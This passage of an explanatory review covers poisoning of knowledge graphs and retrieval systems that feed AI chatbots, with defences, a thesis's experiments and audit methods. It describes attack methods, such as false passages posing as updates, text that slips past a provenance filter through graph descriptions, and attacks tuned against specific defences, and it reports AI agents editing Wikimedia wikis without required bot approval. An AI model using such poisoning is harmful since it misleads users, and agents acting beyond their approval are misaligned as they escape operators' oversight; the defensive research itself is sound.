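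That model relied heavily on who made the edit and only lightly on its content. New and anonymous editors commit more than their share of vandalism, so the approach works on average. It offers much less protection against someone who makes useful edits for a few months before adding a false one.

### A newer detector and what it misses

Trokhymovych and colleagues built a detector, Graph2Text, that pays more attention to content. It processes an edit in four steps:

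1. It compares the old and new versions of the entry and lists every change.
2. It turns each changed triple into words, such as "Bulgaria, anthem, Despacito", and marks whether the editor inserted, removed or replaced it.
3. A language model trained on about 100 languages scores each change, and the system averages the scores.
4. A second model combines this average with facts about the edit and the editor, such as the age of the account.

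The data consisted of 4.8 million edits that people made through Wikidata's website between September 2021 and September 2023. The researchers kept the last three months, about 645,000 edits, for testing. They counted reverted edits as vandalism, after excluding edit wars and cases where people undid their own work.

Patrollers using Graph2Text would have to read 29 percent of all edits to find 99 percent of the reverted ones, compared with 55 percent using ORES, the model Wikimedia had in service. Graph2Text scored a randomly chosen reverted edit higher than a randomly chosen surviving one 92.4 percent of the time.

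Precision, the share of flagged edits that are actually bad, appears only as a curve without stated values, but the other figures allow a rough estimate. Editors had reverted 6.2 percent of the test edits, so if reading 29 percent of all edits finds nearly all the reverted ones, about one in five of the edits read is bad. The same calculation for the setting that finds 70 percent of reverted edits gives slightly over 100 percent, which is impossible, so the published figures cannot be exact. Precision would be lower on the live site because the dataset kept every reverted edit but only a sample of the others.

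The main weakness comes from the labels. Suppose somebody changes a village's population from 4,310 to 4,130. The new value has the right type and contains no odd words. If no editor notices the change, it is labeled a good edit in both the training and test data. The model then learns to accept such edits, and missing them does not lower its score.

A review by an experienced editor only partly addressed this problem. The editor marked 1,000 of the test edits "keep", "revert" or "not sure". Graph2Text again did better than ORES, but the comparison left out the 245 edits marked "not sure". Plausible false values are likely to be in this group, since judging them takes outside evidence.

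Graph2Text also does not process changes to qualifiers, which add details such as dates to a statement, or to ranks, which show which of several values editors prefer. An attacker could therefore promote an outdated value without changing any triple that the model checks. The dataset also excludes edits made by bots or through other software. Vandalism lasts more than twice as long in other languages as in English, and the new detector improved on ORES mostly in English.

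The editor's identity still strongly influences which edits are flagged. Graph2Text flagged anonymous edits 4.4 times as often as those of registered users, down from 5.7 times with ORES. Judging by content alone reduced this ratio to 2.1 but made the detector less accurate. Because the code is public, other researchers can examine it, but an attacker can also use it to test an edit before making it. Trokhymovych and colleagues acknowledge this risk and also say that Wikidata's editors would have to test and discuss the system before it is deployed.

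### Recent cases

On 5 October 2026, the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that hosts Wikipedia and Wikidata, reported that AI agents it believes OpenAI operated had edited its wikis without the approval that bots need. Almost all the edits were tests in sandboxes, which are practice areas, and none appeared on pages that general readers see. A few changed the configuration of a citation tool. The Foundation considers these potentially malicious and thinks the agents were trying to use the tool to fetch data from other sites.

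The agents generated far more traffic than edits. They crawled millions of pages, mainly on Wikidata and the media library Wikimedia Commons, and sent hundreds of thousands of queries to Wikidata's query service. This traffic may have contributed to a partial outage in May. The Foundation found no sign of compromised data and reported no AI answer that changed as a result. However, an outage can affect any system that queries Wikidata live, even if no false triples have been added.

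People have manipulated Wikipedia more successfully. In January 2026, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism reported that Portland Communications, a London public relations firm, had paid a middleman to edit articles for its clients. Some edits placed bad press below more favourable material or qualified it, and others obscured mentions of a terrorist-financing case involving Qatari businessmen. Portland and Qatar did not reply to the Bureau's questions. In a later newsletter, the Bureau identified the clients as Qatar, one of Libya's rival governments and a failing billion-dollar philanthropic project.

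These edits worked mostly by changing emphasis, which makes them hard to classify as vandalism. Alberto Fittarelli, a researcher at the University of Toronto's Citizen Lab, told the Bureau that small, gradual changes tend to last longer. In Citizen Lab's *London PR Firm Rewrites Wikipedia for Governments and Billionaires* (2026), he adds that the resulting story is very hard to take back once it has spread. A system that extracts a graph from such an article might lose a true fact or give it less weight, much as if someone had deleted a triple. There appears to be no published test of whether the Portland edits changed any AI system's answers.

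On Wikimedia Commons, a collection of genuine files can be misleading as a whole. The Polish technology site Spider's Web, in *Rosja zalewa Wikipedię. Potop kłamstw i dezinformacji* (2026), reports the findings of Marcin Żabiński, who heads a Polish institute for social and political technology. When he searched Commons for material on Crimea, a significant part of the results led to Russian sources, including official state material. The files showed rallies in favour of joining Russia and the signing of documents. Russian institutions publish such files in bulk under free licences, while Ukraine may have fewer to offer.

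A vandalism detector would have nothing to flag, since each photograph can be authentic and validly licensed. Żabiński is concerned that AI systems will absorb the imbalance. That is plausible for a model trained on the files and their captions, but the account includes no example of an AI answer or image that changed.

### The dispute over the Pravda network

The most disputed case is the Pravda network, a group of about 150 websites that republish material from Russian state media and pro-Kremlin commentators in dozens of languages. The network published an estimated 3.6 million articles in 2024, yet one of its main English sites had only about 955 visitors a month. The American Sunlight Project, a US non-profit, argues in *Russian networks flood the Internet with propaganda, aiming to corrupt AI chatbots* (Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists) that the sites may be intended for AI systems.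 It calls this tactic "LLM grooming", after large language models.

DFRLab's *Russia-linked Pravda network cited on Wikipedia, LLMs, and X* (2025) found the Pravda network's domains cited as sources in Wikipedia articles and appearing in chatbot answers. A Wikipedia reference to one of these domains can make a claim look better supported to human editors and to any software that counts references without assessing their reliability.

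NewsGuard, a company that rates news sites, reported in *A Well-funded Moscow-based Global 'News' Network has Infected Western Artificial Intelligence Tools* (Sadeghi and Blachez, 2025) that ten leading chatbots repeated the network's false claims 33 percent of the time. Its July 2024 audit had found a rate of 32 percent for claims from another Russian operation. *LLMs grooming or data voids?* (Alyukov, Makhortykh and colleagues, 2025), a study in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, reported a very different figure.

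| | Sadeghi and Blachez | Alyukov and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbots | 10 | 4 |
| Questions | 15 false claims, each put in three ways | 13, five of them taken from NewsGuard |
| Wording | Neutral, leading, or designed to produce misinformation | Neutral, asking for yes or no, an explanation and sources |
| Responses | 450 | 416 |
| Counted as false | Repeats the claim, even with a caveat urging caution | Confirms the claim |
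| False responses | 33.6% | 5% |
| Responses with a link to the network | 12% | 8% |

The two studies differ much more in how often the chatbots gave false answers than in how often the network's links appeared. This suggests that the wording of the questions, the scoring rules and the choice of chatbots explain much of the gap. Two thirds of NewsGuard's prompts either assumed that the claim was true or tried to produce misinformation. The neutral prompts would have allowed the fairest comparison, but NewsGuard's full report does not give separate results for them.

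Alyukov and colleagues also criticise NewsGuard for not publishing all its prompts and for mixing repeated claims with claims that chatbots had flagged as disinformation. The second criticism seems too strong. NewsGuard put responses that refuted a claim in a separate category, and these made up 48 percent of the total. However, it did count a response as false if it repeated a claim with a warning.

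Alyukov and colleagues attribute the links to data voids, which are topics that few reliable sources cover. They reason that if the network had influenced chatbots broadly, its links should appear in answers to all kinds of questions. But all 34 appeared in answers to narrow questions about claims that reputable media had barely covered, and none in answers to the three general questions, such as whether NATO forces fight in Ukraine. The chatbot used the link to support the false claim in only four of the 34.

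This evidence is suggestive but limited. Three general questions are a small sample, and the links came from only two chatbots, 28 from Microsoft's Copilot and 6 from Grok. Google's Gemini gave 14 of the 21 false answers without linking to the network. Those answers might reflect training data, other websites or invention by the model. Studying citations can show what a chatbot retrieved, but reveals little about what the model learned in training, which is the route that "grooming" most naturally describes.

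NewsGuard's numbers have the same limitation. Of the 450 chatbot responses it tested, 151 were false and 56 linked to the network, so at least 95 false responses contained no such link. Some of these may still have drawn on the network, since two of the ten chatbots never cite sources. But the network republishes claims from elsewhere, so the chatbots could have taken them from the original sources.

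The two explanations are compatible, because an attacker could deliberately fill a data void, where a false page has the least competition. Alyukov and colleagues say they can't rule this out, but they doubt it here because the network copies pro-Kremlin material regardless of how well other media cover the topic. For an operator, obscure subjects are most at risk under either explanation, just as entities with few facts were the easiest to shift in the experiments on embedding models.

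Both studies show that text from the network reached chatbot answers. One response in NewsGuard's audit cited an article from the network for a false story about Ukrainian soldiers burning an effigy of Donald Trump. Neither study compared answers with and without the network's pages, so their results don't show how many false answers the network caused.

Later tests have not settled the question. ISD, a research organisation that studies disinformation, found that almost a fifth of chatbot responses cited Russian state-attributed sources, a broader category than the Pravda network. It said it could not tell whether grooming was happening on a large scale because access to data was limited. In November 2025, an author at the University of Technology Sydney (2025) put two of NewsGuard's questions to ChatGPT and Copilot, and both called the claims false. The author describes the test as anecdotal,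 and one attempt per question is weak evidence because a chatbot's answers can vary. When Alyukov and colleagues repeated their questions, Gemini's answers on whether the false claim was true differed between runs 17 percent of the time.

There appears to be no published retest of the same claims on 2026 models, although similar campaigns continue. Navaroli describes a fake American think tank's website, which an advertising firm created under subcontracts from the Israeli government. The site published about a hundred reports, totaling more than half a million words, in nine days. According to the Guardian, which she cites, the aim was to prime chatbots to make pro-Israel arguments. She doesn't report any test of whether the chatbots' answers changed.

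## Defences and what they cost

An operator can defend a graph-based system at four points: when facts enter the graph, when the system retrieves them, when it follows the links between them and when it writes the answer. A defence at the first point can keep false facts out of the graph, but somebody has to decide which sources to trust. Later defences have to tell false facts from true ones by their content or their links, and they can reject true facts by mistake.

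### Controlling what enters the graph

Access rights are the simplest control. Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues recommend read-only tools for agents, and these have little downside if the agents only need to look things up. Read-only tools do not protect a graph that software extracts from documents.

A knowledge graph built from documents needs admission control, a check on each document before the system indexes it. One method uses a manifest, which lists approved files with a hash of each. A hash is a short code calculated from a file's contents, and changing even one character produces a different code. If the responsible editor digitally signs the manifest, the system can confirm that a file is the approved version and that the list came from that editor. One recommendation for building regulations is to use a signed manifest and keep a log of every document that enters the collection.

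A hash can show that a copy of Wikipedia matches the published snapshot, but it can't detect a false edit that was already in the snapshot. Requiring approval for new documents delays genuine ones. An amendment to a regulation, for example, stays out of the system until somebody approves it, even though it may be the document users most need.

Some systems also apply rules when a new fact conflicts with an old one. A 2026 protocol compares the timestamps and confidence scores of conflicting relations before they enter the graph. A related system, LedgerRAG, records the evidence for each claim, including its period of validity and the authority of its source, and uses this record to decide when to search again.

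Preferring newer facts makes sense for subjects that change, but GRAGPoison and KEPo exploit this preference by presenting false facts as updates. Using a document's arrival date instead of its stated date would not help, because the attacker's document really is newer. A rule that keeps only one fact can also delete true ones. For example, Stuxnet uses both DLL Injection and a rootkit, so a second object for "uses" does not contradict the first.

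### Filtering what the system retrieves

A provenance filter checks the source of each retrieved passage against an approved list, then removes unapproved passages or lowers their rank. Because it checks only the source, an attacker can't get past it by writing more convincing text. A milder approach is to keep the passage and label it with how far the model should trust it. Liang and colleagues did this, and their labels roughly halved GRAGPoison's success rate.

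Other filters check the retrieved passages for signs of an attack. RAGuard, a 2026 defence for plain RAG, removes each retrieved document in turn and flags any whose removal changes the answer. According to He, this filter alone eliminated successful attacks in its designers' tests. However, it requires generating a new answer for every document removed. It might also flag a true document that is the only source for an answer, since removing it would change the answer.

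Corroboration means accepting a fact only if another source supports it. This works well if the attacker cannot tamper with the other source, as in tests by Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues, where a code search exposed false database entries. Agreement among passages from one open collection is weaker evidence, because an attacker who can add one false passage can often add five that agree.

### Voting with a guarantee

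*Certifiably Robust RAG against Retrieval Corruption* (Xiang, Wu and colleagues, 2024) introduces RobustRAG, a form of corroboration with a mathematical guarantee. The system divides the retrieved passages into groups of one or more, has the language model answer from each group separately, and combines the answers. A false passage can therefore change only its own group's answer before the answers are combined.

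Suppose a question has a fixed set of possible answers, and the system answers it separately from each of ten passages, counting each result as a vote. Seven votes go to A, two go to B and one goes to neither. An attacker who rewrites passages does the most damage by turning votes for A into votes for B.

| Passages switched from A to B | Votes for A | Votes for B | Winner |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 2 | A |
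| 1 | 6 | 3 | A |
| 2 | 5 | 4 | A |
| 3 | 4 | 5 | B |

Rewriting k′ passages can reduce the leader's margin by 2k′, so the result is certain only if the margin is larger than 2k′. Here the margin is 5, so A wins whichever two passages the attacker rewrites and whatever the new text contains, but its win is not guaranteed if the attacker rewrites three.

Xiang and colleagues mostly consider an attacker who adds passages. If the system reads only the top ten, k′ new passages push out the k′ lowest-ranked ones. The leading answer is safe if its margin among the remaining passages is larger than k′. Suppose seven of the original ten passages support A, two support B and one is undecided, and the attacker adds three for B. If the three that drop out all supported A, B wins by 5 to 4. If they were the two for B and the undecided one, A still wins by 7 to 3.

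Simple voting fails when the model answers in free text, because two responses can give the same answer in different words. RobustRAG has two ways around this:

- Keywords: the system counts each keyword once per response and keeps those that appear in enough responses. The model then writes a final answer from these keywords alone, without seeing the passages.
- Next-word probabilities: as the model writes, the system adds up the probabilities that each group gives to each possible next word. One group can add at most 1 to a word's total. If the top two words are too close, the system can use the word that the model would choose without any retrieved text.

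To calculate a guarantee for the keyword method, software first sorts the keywords by count. Whatever the attacker adds, keywords with high counts always survive and those with low counts never do, so the attacker controls only the ones in between. The software generates an answer for every combination of these and takes the worst result. If there are more than about 15 of them, there are too many combinations to check, and the question gets no guarantee.

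On RealtimeQA, a set of questions about current events, RobustRAG answered 71 percent correctly without an attack, compared with 69 percent for plain RAG. It was guaranteed to answer 38 percent of the questions correctly under any attack within the assumed limit. Against actual attacks, including PoisonedRAG, RobustRAG reduced the attack success rate from over 90 percent to about 10 percent.

The evaluation mainly assumes one false passage among ten. PoisonedRAG normally adds five per question, and if all five reached the top ten, the true answer could get at most half the votes. The tested language models, such as GPT-3.5 and Llama 2, are also old.

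Isolating the passages makes it harder to answer questions that need facts from more than one of them. If one passage shows that Stuxnet uses DLL injection and another explains how to block that technique, the model needs both to answer how to mitigate Stuxnet. Larger groups are more likely to contain both passages, but they reduce the number of votes. Ten passages in two groups of five give only two votes, so a single false passage could produce a tie. The system must also run the language model once per group and, with the keyword method, once more for the final answer.

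### Does the guarantee survive in a graph?

RobustRAG's guarantee depends on each false passage affecting only one group. A graph extracted from text can break this condition, although this is an inference from the two designs, not an experimental result.

Microsoft GraphRAG merges text from many chunks into one description of an entity such as DLL Injection. Suppose an attacker's document changes that description, and the system answers by voting across ten separate pieces of graph context. If eight of them contain the description, one false document can corrupt eight votes. The voting rule still works, but k′ is 8 instead of 1. The operator would have to know how far each document's content had spread through the graph before relying on any guarantee.

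An operator could restore the condition by dividing the documents into ten sets, building a separate graph from each, and taking a vote among the ten graphs' answers. One false document could then corrupt only one vote. But the graphs would lose every link between documents in different sets. If one set contained the report on Stuxnet and another the report on mitigating DLL injection, neither graph could answer the two-hop question. Connecting facts from different documents is one of the main reasons to build a graph, so securing the guarantee this way could make the graph much less useful.

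### Checking the links in a graph

HoG-GRAG, which Alizadeh Noughabi, Zarrinkalam and Dehghantanha presented at the 2026 meeting of the Association for Computational Linguistics, checks each step towards an answer. According to He, it splits a multi-hop question into ordered sub-questions, looks for inconsistencies at each hop and prunes the entities and relations that seem compromised. For the question about Stuxnet, the first sub-question would be which technique the malware uses, and the second would be what mitigates that technique. If an attacker had added a false relation to Process Hollowing, the system could remove it at the first step, before it misdirected the search.

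The design implies two risks. If the system wrongly prunes a true link, it breaks the path to the answer just as an attacker's deletion would. Pruning also cannot restore a link that an attacker has deleted.

*DMI-RAG* (Fei, Fei and colleagues, 2026), a conference poster from the group behind AuthSelect, trains the language model itself to cope with a damaged graph. It distinguishes semantic damage, where a triple has the wrong meaning, from structural damage, where links are missing or lead the wrong way. For example, changing the link between DLL Injection and Behavior Prevention on Endpoint from "mitigated by" to "uses" is semantic damage, while deleting the link is structural.

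Each type of damage has its own training method. For semantic damage, the model learns from pairs of responses to prefer the one from a clean graph over the one from a damaged graph. For structural damage, it learns to represent part of a graph similarly after harmless changes but differently after harmful ones. Two other models generate these changes, and the harmful ones become more difficult as the main model improves.

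The poster reports tests that used questions from HotpotQA and a damaged version of Wikidata5M, a graph taken from Wikidata. The table shows the share of its previous accuracy that each system lost. ATM, an earlier training method, was the best of the alternatives.

| Links damaged | Loss with DMI-RAG | Loss with ATM |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 4.2% | 12.3% |
| 20% | 8.9% | 21.4% |
| 30% | 13.9% | 29.9% |

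With 30 percent of links damaged, DMI-RAG's share of exactly correct answers fell from 46.2 to 39.8 percent. RobustRAG's fell from 41.7 to 28.9 percent, but this does not test its guarantee, which covers only a small number of false passages. Leaving out the semantic training lowered DMI-RAG's score by 4.0 points, and leaving out the structural training lowered it by 2.2. Removing the gradual increase in difficulty lowered it by 8.3.

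DMI-RAG did not lose accuracy on the undamaged graph, so its main drawback is the computation it needs. Training takes three or four rounds of about 13 hours each on 16 A100 GPUs, or roughly 620 to 830 GPU-hours. Answers also take 38 percent longer, an increase that Fei and colleagues call negligible.

The test divided the damage equally among added links, deleted links and changed relations. Even its lowest level damaged a tenth of all links, a far larger change than the three nodes used to mislead agents in *Oracle Poisoning*. A model that withstands widespread damage could still accept a few false facts on the only path to an answer.

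### Checking the answer against its evidence

After the model has written an answer, a second model can check whether the passages cited in each sentence support it, contradict it or do neither, a task called natural language inference. The system can then withhold an answer that lacks support.

This check can catch claims that the language model invented. It is less useful against poisoning, because a false passage does support the false answer. In He's experiments without a provenance filter, 115 wrong answers passed such a check, and 110 of them cited a false passage. The checking model assigned higher confidence to these wrong answers than to the correct ones. He's paper also cites a study in which a similar check reliably blocked hidden instructions but had difficulty detecting swapped names.

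Asking the language model to rate its confidence works no better. In another of the thesis's tests, the model rated each answer from 1 to 5. Under a text attack, it gave the top rating to 134 answers to attacked questions, and only 11.9 percent of these were correct. Users cannot rely on tone either, since the model worded wrong answers about as firmly as correct ones.

### Eight combinations on one system

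A November 2026 master's thesis by He on UK building regulations tested defences at retrieval, in the graph and at the answer, both separately and together. It covers one system, LightRAG with a DeepSeek language model. The author wrote the questions and ran the analysis, but registered ten hypotheses before the first attack, along with the tests and thresholds for judging them, which made it harder to choose a favourable measure afterwards.

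The official guidance produced 850 chunks and a graph of 12,113 entities. Each of the 150 questions is about a requirement, such as the minimum width of an escape stair, and the attacker wants the system to give a different value. Each question was asked three times, and an attack counted as successful if it worked at least twice. With five false passages per question, the text attack, modelled on PoisonedRAG, succeeded on 33 questions and the graph attack, modelled on GRAGPoison, on 22.

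He had predicted that the graph attack would do better. It did worse, but the difference was too small to meet the study's threshold for significance, so the graph attack may not be weaker. These counts also understate the damage from both attacks. The correct value disappeared from about 60 percent of answers under the text attack and about half under the graph attack, often without the attacker's value replacing it.

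The three defences were:

- Provenance filter: passages from files on the manifest get a high trust score and others a low one, so unlisted passages fall too far down the ranking to enter the prompt. Similarity to the question and signs of unusual text also affect the score.
- Graph check: software compares numbers in the graph's relations with a table of 145 entries from the official text and deletes relations that contradict it.
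- Answer check: a model compares each sentence with its cited evidence. Unless the evidence supports the sentence, the system withholds the answer and advises the user to check the original document.

The table shows how all eight combinations performed against the graph attack, which targeted 72 of the 150 questions. Attack success, refusals and the first column of correct answers cover these 72. The last column covers the other 78. A refusal counts as a wrong answer.

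| Defences | Attack success | Refused | Correct, attacked questions | Correct, other questions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 15.7% | 0% | 42.1% | 89.7% |
| Provenance filter | 2.3% | 0% | 85.6% | 92.3% |
| Graph check | 16.7% | 0% | 44.9% | 87.2% |
| Answer check | 4.6% | 72.2% | 4.6% | 15.4% |
| Filter and graph check | 1.9% | 0.9% | 84.3% | 91.0% |
| Filter and answer check | 0% | 76.9% | 19.4% | 32.1% |
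| Graph check and answer check | 4.6% | 68.5% | 6.9% | 17.9% |
| All three | 0% | 79.6% | 16.7% | about 23% |

The answer check reduced attack success mainly by refusing to answer, and when used alone it lowered accuracy on unattacked questions by 74 points. It withheld 156 of the 216 responses to attacked questions (72 questions, three times each). Of the remaining 60, 10 were successful attacks, or 16.7 percent, which is slightly more than without any defence. The share of correct answers fell from 42.1 percent without a defence to 16.7 percent among those 60, so the check withheld correct answers more often than wrong ones.

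In this version of the check, the checking model had to compare each sentence with many unrelated chunks because LightRAG cites whole files instead of passages. In these runs, it withheld answers only because it could not confirm them, and it never classified a sentence as contradicted. A system with more precise citations might refuse far fewer questions.

The graph check made no measurable difference. Its table covered only about half the questions, and the attacker's text altered the conditions under which a rule applied without contradicting the rule's number. Even when the check deleted a relation, the original passage could still enter the prompt.

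The defences also interfered with one another. The provenance filter alone raised the share of correct answers to attacked questions by 43.5 percentage points. With the answer check also active, the filter added only 14.8 points, because the answer check kept withholding answers that the filter had made correct. Two later batches, run after corrections to the answer check and the graph check, showed the same overall pattern.

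### What the provenance filter missed

The provenance filter did not measurably reduce accuracy, but the test made this result likely because every genuine document was on the manifest and got the same trust score, so the score could not change their order. In a separate test on a clean index, accuracy stayed the same, though the uncertainty range included losses of up to 4.64 points, just inside the registered limit of 5. A second version of the filter, which used a different type of graph search to identify unusual passages, reduced accuracy by 32 points.

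To see what happens to a genuine document not on the list, He indexed a real 2026 amendment to the fire safety guidance and asked 20 questions that depended on it.

| Amendment | Correct answers out of 20 |
|---|---|
| Not in the system | 3 |
| Indexed but not on the manifest | 17 |
| Indexed and on the manifest | 16 |

The filter kept the unlisted amendment's passages out of the prompt, but the system could still answer the questions. LightRAG had written descriptions of the amendment's entities and relations while indexing it, and the filter did not check those descriptions. For 16 of the questions, He could search the prompt for wording found only in the amendment. That wording appeared in the graph descriptions for 14 of the 16 questions and never in the passages.

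False text also reached the prompt through the graph descriptions. With only the filter active, five of the 216 responses were still successful attacks, although none of them cited a false passage. In a later batch, He captured the full prompt three times for each of two similar cases. Each time, the false claim was in the graph descriptions and not in the passages.

Rejecting unlisted documents before indexing would close this route, and He recommends doing so. But it would keep out genuine amendments not yet approved. In the test above, the number of correct answers would presumably drop from 17 to about 3 until the amendment was added to the manifest. Another option is to attach provenance to every description, which is difficult because one description can combine text from several documents.

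### Reading a low success rate

Before the experiments, He required the defences to cut the attack success rate to 10 percent or half the undefended rate, whichever was lower, which came to 7.9 percent. Six of the seven combinations of defences met this target, including all four with the answer check. Using all three defences reduced the attack success rate to 0 percent, compared with 2.3 percent for the filter alone, but only 16.7 percent of the attacked questions were then answered correctly, compared with 85.6 percent for the filter alone.

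A success rate should be reported with the refusal rate and clean accuracy. One review of earlier work on defences found no paper that reported the refusal rate, although some gave accuracy figures that partly reveal it.

These figures can still miss some attacks. He wrote three false notices announcing that a 2026 amendment had changed a requirement, and tested each on two indexes. All 18 answers repeated the false value and said that it replaced the original, so a reader would have come away with the wrong requirement. But because the answers also stated the original value, none counted as a successful attack, and the scoring rule marked ten fully correct.

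### Attackers who know the defence

Defences often look strong only because they were tested against attacks that weren't designed to get past them. Xiang and colleagues point out that stronger attacks have repeatedly disproved claims of robustness in AI security. They cite a RAG example in which a reranker, a model that re-sorts the retrieved passages, suppressed false text until the attacker changed about one percent of the text's characters. The attack then regained most of its success.

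RobustRAG's guarantee holds even if the attacker knows the defence, the model, the documents and the question, as long as the attacker is limited to k′ passages. However, an attacker with this knowledge can also work out how many passages would exceed that limit, so the operator needs another way to keep false passages out of the results.

The *DMI-RAG* poster claims that the defence resisted three attackers with full knowledge of it. The first targeted the semantic training, the second was limited to small changes and the third targeted both types of training. Fei and colleagues report that the system detected every attack by the first and that detection remained effective against the third. They do not report how many questions the system answered correctly in these tests, so the results cannot be compared with those for ordinary damage.

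He built a separate attack against each of the three defences. The first reworded the false text to improve its ranking, the second changed values that the table of official numbers did not cover, and the third placed a supporting sentence beside each false claim. Even with no defence active, all three succeeded less often than the ordinary graph attack, at 12.0, 0.5 and 8.8 percent respectively, compared with 15.7 percent. The second attack found a suitable value for only 32 of the 72 questions.

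With all three defences active, none of these attacks succeeded. Rewording a document cannot add it to the manifest, so the filter removed all the false passages. A second test used only the answer check, and the attack designed to defeat it still gained nothing. But in that test the system answered only about 2 percent of the questions under the ordinary attack, so there was little chance of detecting any improvement in the attack. The attacker was also meant to revise the text using the checking model's verdicts, but the software never passed them back.

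False text still got past the filter only through the graph descriptions, which none of the three attacks targeted. An attacker who knew how LightRAG builds its graph could write text designed to survive extraction and merging. The thesis identifies this weakness but does not test such an attack.

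## How to audit a knowledge graph

No defence keeps out every false fact, so operators also have to check the facts already in the graph. The standard audit checks a random sample of triples to estimate what share of the graph is correct. This works well for ordinary errors, but in a large graph it will almost certainly miss a few targeted edits. To find those, auditors have to examine changes to the graph and the facts that important answers depend on.

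### Estimating accuracy from a sample

The accuracy of a graph is the number of correct triples divided by the total. Nobody can check millions of triples by hand, so auditors draw a random sample, judge each triple against outside evidence and report an estimate with an interval around it. The sample they need is:

n = z²p(1 − p) / e²

Here p is the expected accuracy, e is the margin of error, and z is 1.96 for 95 percent confidence. For a graph that is about 90 percent accurate and a margin of 5 percentage points, n is 1.96² × 0.9 × 0.1 / 0.05², or about 139 triples. For a graph that is 50 percent accurate, n rises to 385 triples with the same margin.

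The formula for the sample size does not include the size of the graph. In *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Knowledge Graph Accuracy*, Marchesin and Silvello (2024) needed to check an average of 116 triples to estimate the accuracy of a small set of sports facts, and 131 for an artificial graph of more than 100 million triples. Both were about 90 percent accurate.

Most of the cost is people's time. Gao, Li and colleagues (2019), in *Efficient Knowledge Graph Accuracy Evaluation*, point out that before judging a triple about Michael Jordan, an annotator must work out whether it means the basketball player or the computer scientist. Later studies use their estimates of 45 seconds to identify an entity and 25 seconds to verify each fact about it. Checking several facts about the same entity is therefore cheaper than checking the same number about different entities. The usual method, two-stage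 weighted cluster sampling, works as follows:

1. Draw entities at random, with a probability proportional to the number of triples that have the entity as their subject.
2. Draw a few triples, usually up to three or five, about each one.
3. Calculate the accuracy for each entity and average the results.

Cluster sampling, in which the auditor checks several triples about each sampled entity, makes an audit faster. Checking 106 triples about 22 entities takes about one hour, compared with about 2.2 hours for 114 triples about 114 entities. Gao and colleagues report savings of up to 60 percent, and up to 80 percent when a graph grows and the auditor can reuse earlier judgements. Their method for growing graphs covers only added triples, not deleted ones. *Efficient and Reliable Estimation of Named Entity Linking Quality* (2026) applies cluster sampling to the related problem of checking whether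 software has matched the names in a text to the right entities.

### Better intervals

The simplest interval, the Wald interval, can be badly wrong for an accurate graph. Marchesin and Silvello illustrate this with three auditors who each sample a graph whose true accuracy is 90 percent. They recommend the Wilson interval, which allows for errors a small sample may have missed.

| Correct triples in the sample | Wald interval | Wilson interval |
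|---|---|---|
| 30 of 30 | 100% to 100% | 89% to 100% |
| 53 of 55 | 91% to 101% | 88% to 99% |
| 126 of 140 | 85% to 95% | 84% to 94% |

The first auditor would report perfect accuracy with no uncertainty, which happens often with very accurate graphs. In a set of facts from YAGO that was 99 percent accurate, about three quarters of samples of 30 would contain no error. Wald intervals that should have contained the true accuracy 95 percent of the time did so only 20 percent of the time.

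Marchesin and Silvello (2025), in *Credible Intervals for Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation*, replaced the Wilson interval with a Bayesian one. It starts from a prior, an assumption about the accuracy before anyone checks a triple, and updates this with each judgement. The resulting interval is easier to interpret because, given the prior and the sample, the true accuracy has a 95 percent probability of lying inside it. Their method tries three neutral priors at once and stops when any of them gives a narrow enough interval. In the most favourable test, which required 99 percent confidence, it took 47 percent less work than the Wilson method. The table shows the average work needed for a margin of 5 points at 95 percent confidence.

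| Facts from | Accuracy | Random sample | Cluster sample |
|---|---|---|---|
| YAGO | 99% | 32 triples, 0.6 hours | 31 triples, 0.4 hours |
| NELL, a graph extracted from the web | 91% | 96 triples, 1.8 hours | 112 triples, 1.4 hours |
| DBpedia | 85% | 182 triples, 3.5 hours | 222 triples, 2.6 hours |
| Artificial graph, 101 million triples | 90% | 114 triples, 2.2 hours | 106 triples, 1.0 hours |

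An auditor who knows the accuracy of similar graphs can use it as the prior. With priors based on two such graphs, the DBpedia audit required checking 63 triples instead of 222. This shortcut would be risky after a suspected attack. One of those priors carried as much weight as 100 checked triples, 90 of them correct. A similar prior taken from last year's audit would count as evidence that nothing had changed since.

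### Why random samples miss targeted edits

In their tests on a graph of 42 million nodes, Kereopa-Yorke and colleagues added 19 false ones. The probability that a random sample of 10,000 nodes contains at least one of them is:

1 − (1 − 19/42,000,000)^10,000 ≈ 0.0045

The audit would have about a 0.45 percent chance of finding at least one of the 19. To raise that to 95 percent, auditors would have to check about 6.1 million nodes, which would take almost 120,000 hours at 70 seconds each.

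Finding no errors in the sample of 10,000 would not be very reassuring either. It would show, with 95 percent confidence, that less than 0.03 percent of the graph is false, which still allows for about 12,600 false nodes. Even a graph that is 99.99 percent accurate could contain 4,200 false nodes, and most of the attacks in *Oracle Poisoning* needed three or four false nodes.

Accuracy also counts every triple equally. If an attacker replaces the mitigation triple in the malware graph with a false one, six of the seven triples are still correct, but all three answers about mitigation are wrong. If the attacker deletes the triple instead, sampling can't find the edit, because it only draws triples that are still in the graph.

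### Checking the facts that answers depend on

Auditors can use software to help choose which triples to check, instead of choosing them at random. *Utility-Oriented Knowledge Graph Accuracy Estimation with Limited Annotations*, by Marchesin, Silvello and Alonso, describes an audit of DBpedia that combined sampling with active learning, in which software uses earlier judgements to help choose the next triples to check.

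A sensitivity audit goes further and starts from the questions that users ask. The auditor records the system's answers, deletes one triple in a test copy of the graph and asks the questions again. The triples that change the most answers are the first ones to check by hand. Take three questions about the original malware graph:

- A: How can a defender mitigate Stuxnet?
- B: How can a defender mitigate Duqu?
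- C: What broader kind of technique does BlackEnergy use?

| Triple | Questions that need it | Number |
|---|---|---|
| (DLL Injection, mitigated by, Behavior Prevention on Endpoint) | A, B | 2 |
| (Stuxnet, uses, DLL Injection) | A | 1 |
| (Duqu, uses, DLL Injection) | B | 1 |
| (BlackEnergy, uses, DLL Injection) | C | 1 |
| (DLL Injection, kind of, Process Injection) | C | 1 |
| (Stuxnet, uses, Rootkit) | none | 0 |
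| (Stuxnet, targets, industrial control systems) | none | 0 |

The first five triples all involve the hub, DLL Injection, so the auditor can't use degree to decide which to check first. Counting the questions that depend on each triple puts the mitigation link first. The auditor can also weight questions by how often people ask them. If users ask question C 100 times a day and the others ten times each, each of the two triples behind C supports 100 answers a day, while the mitigation link supports 20.

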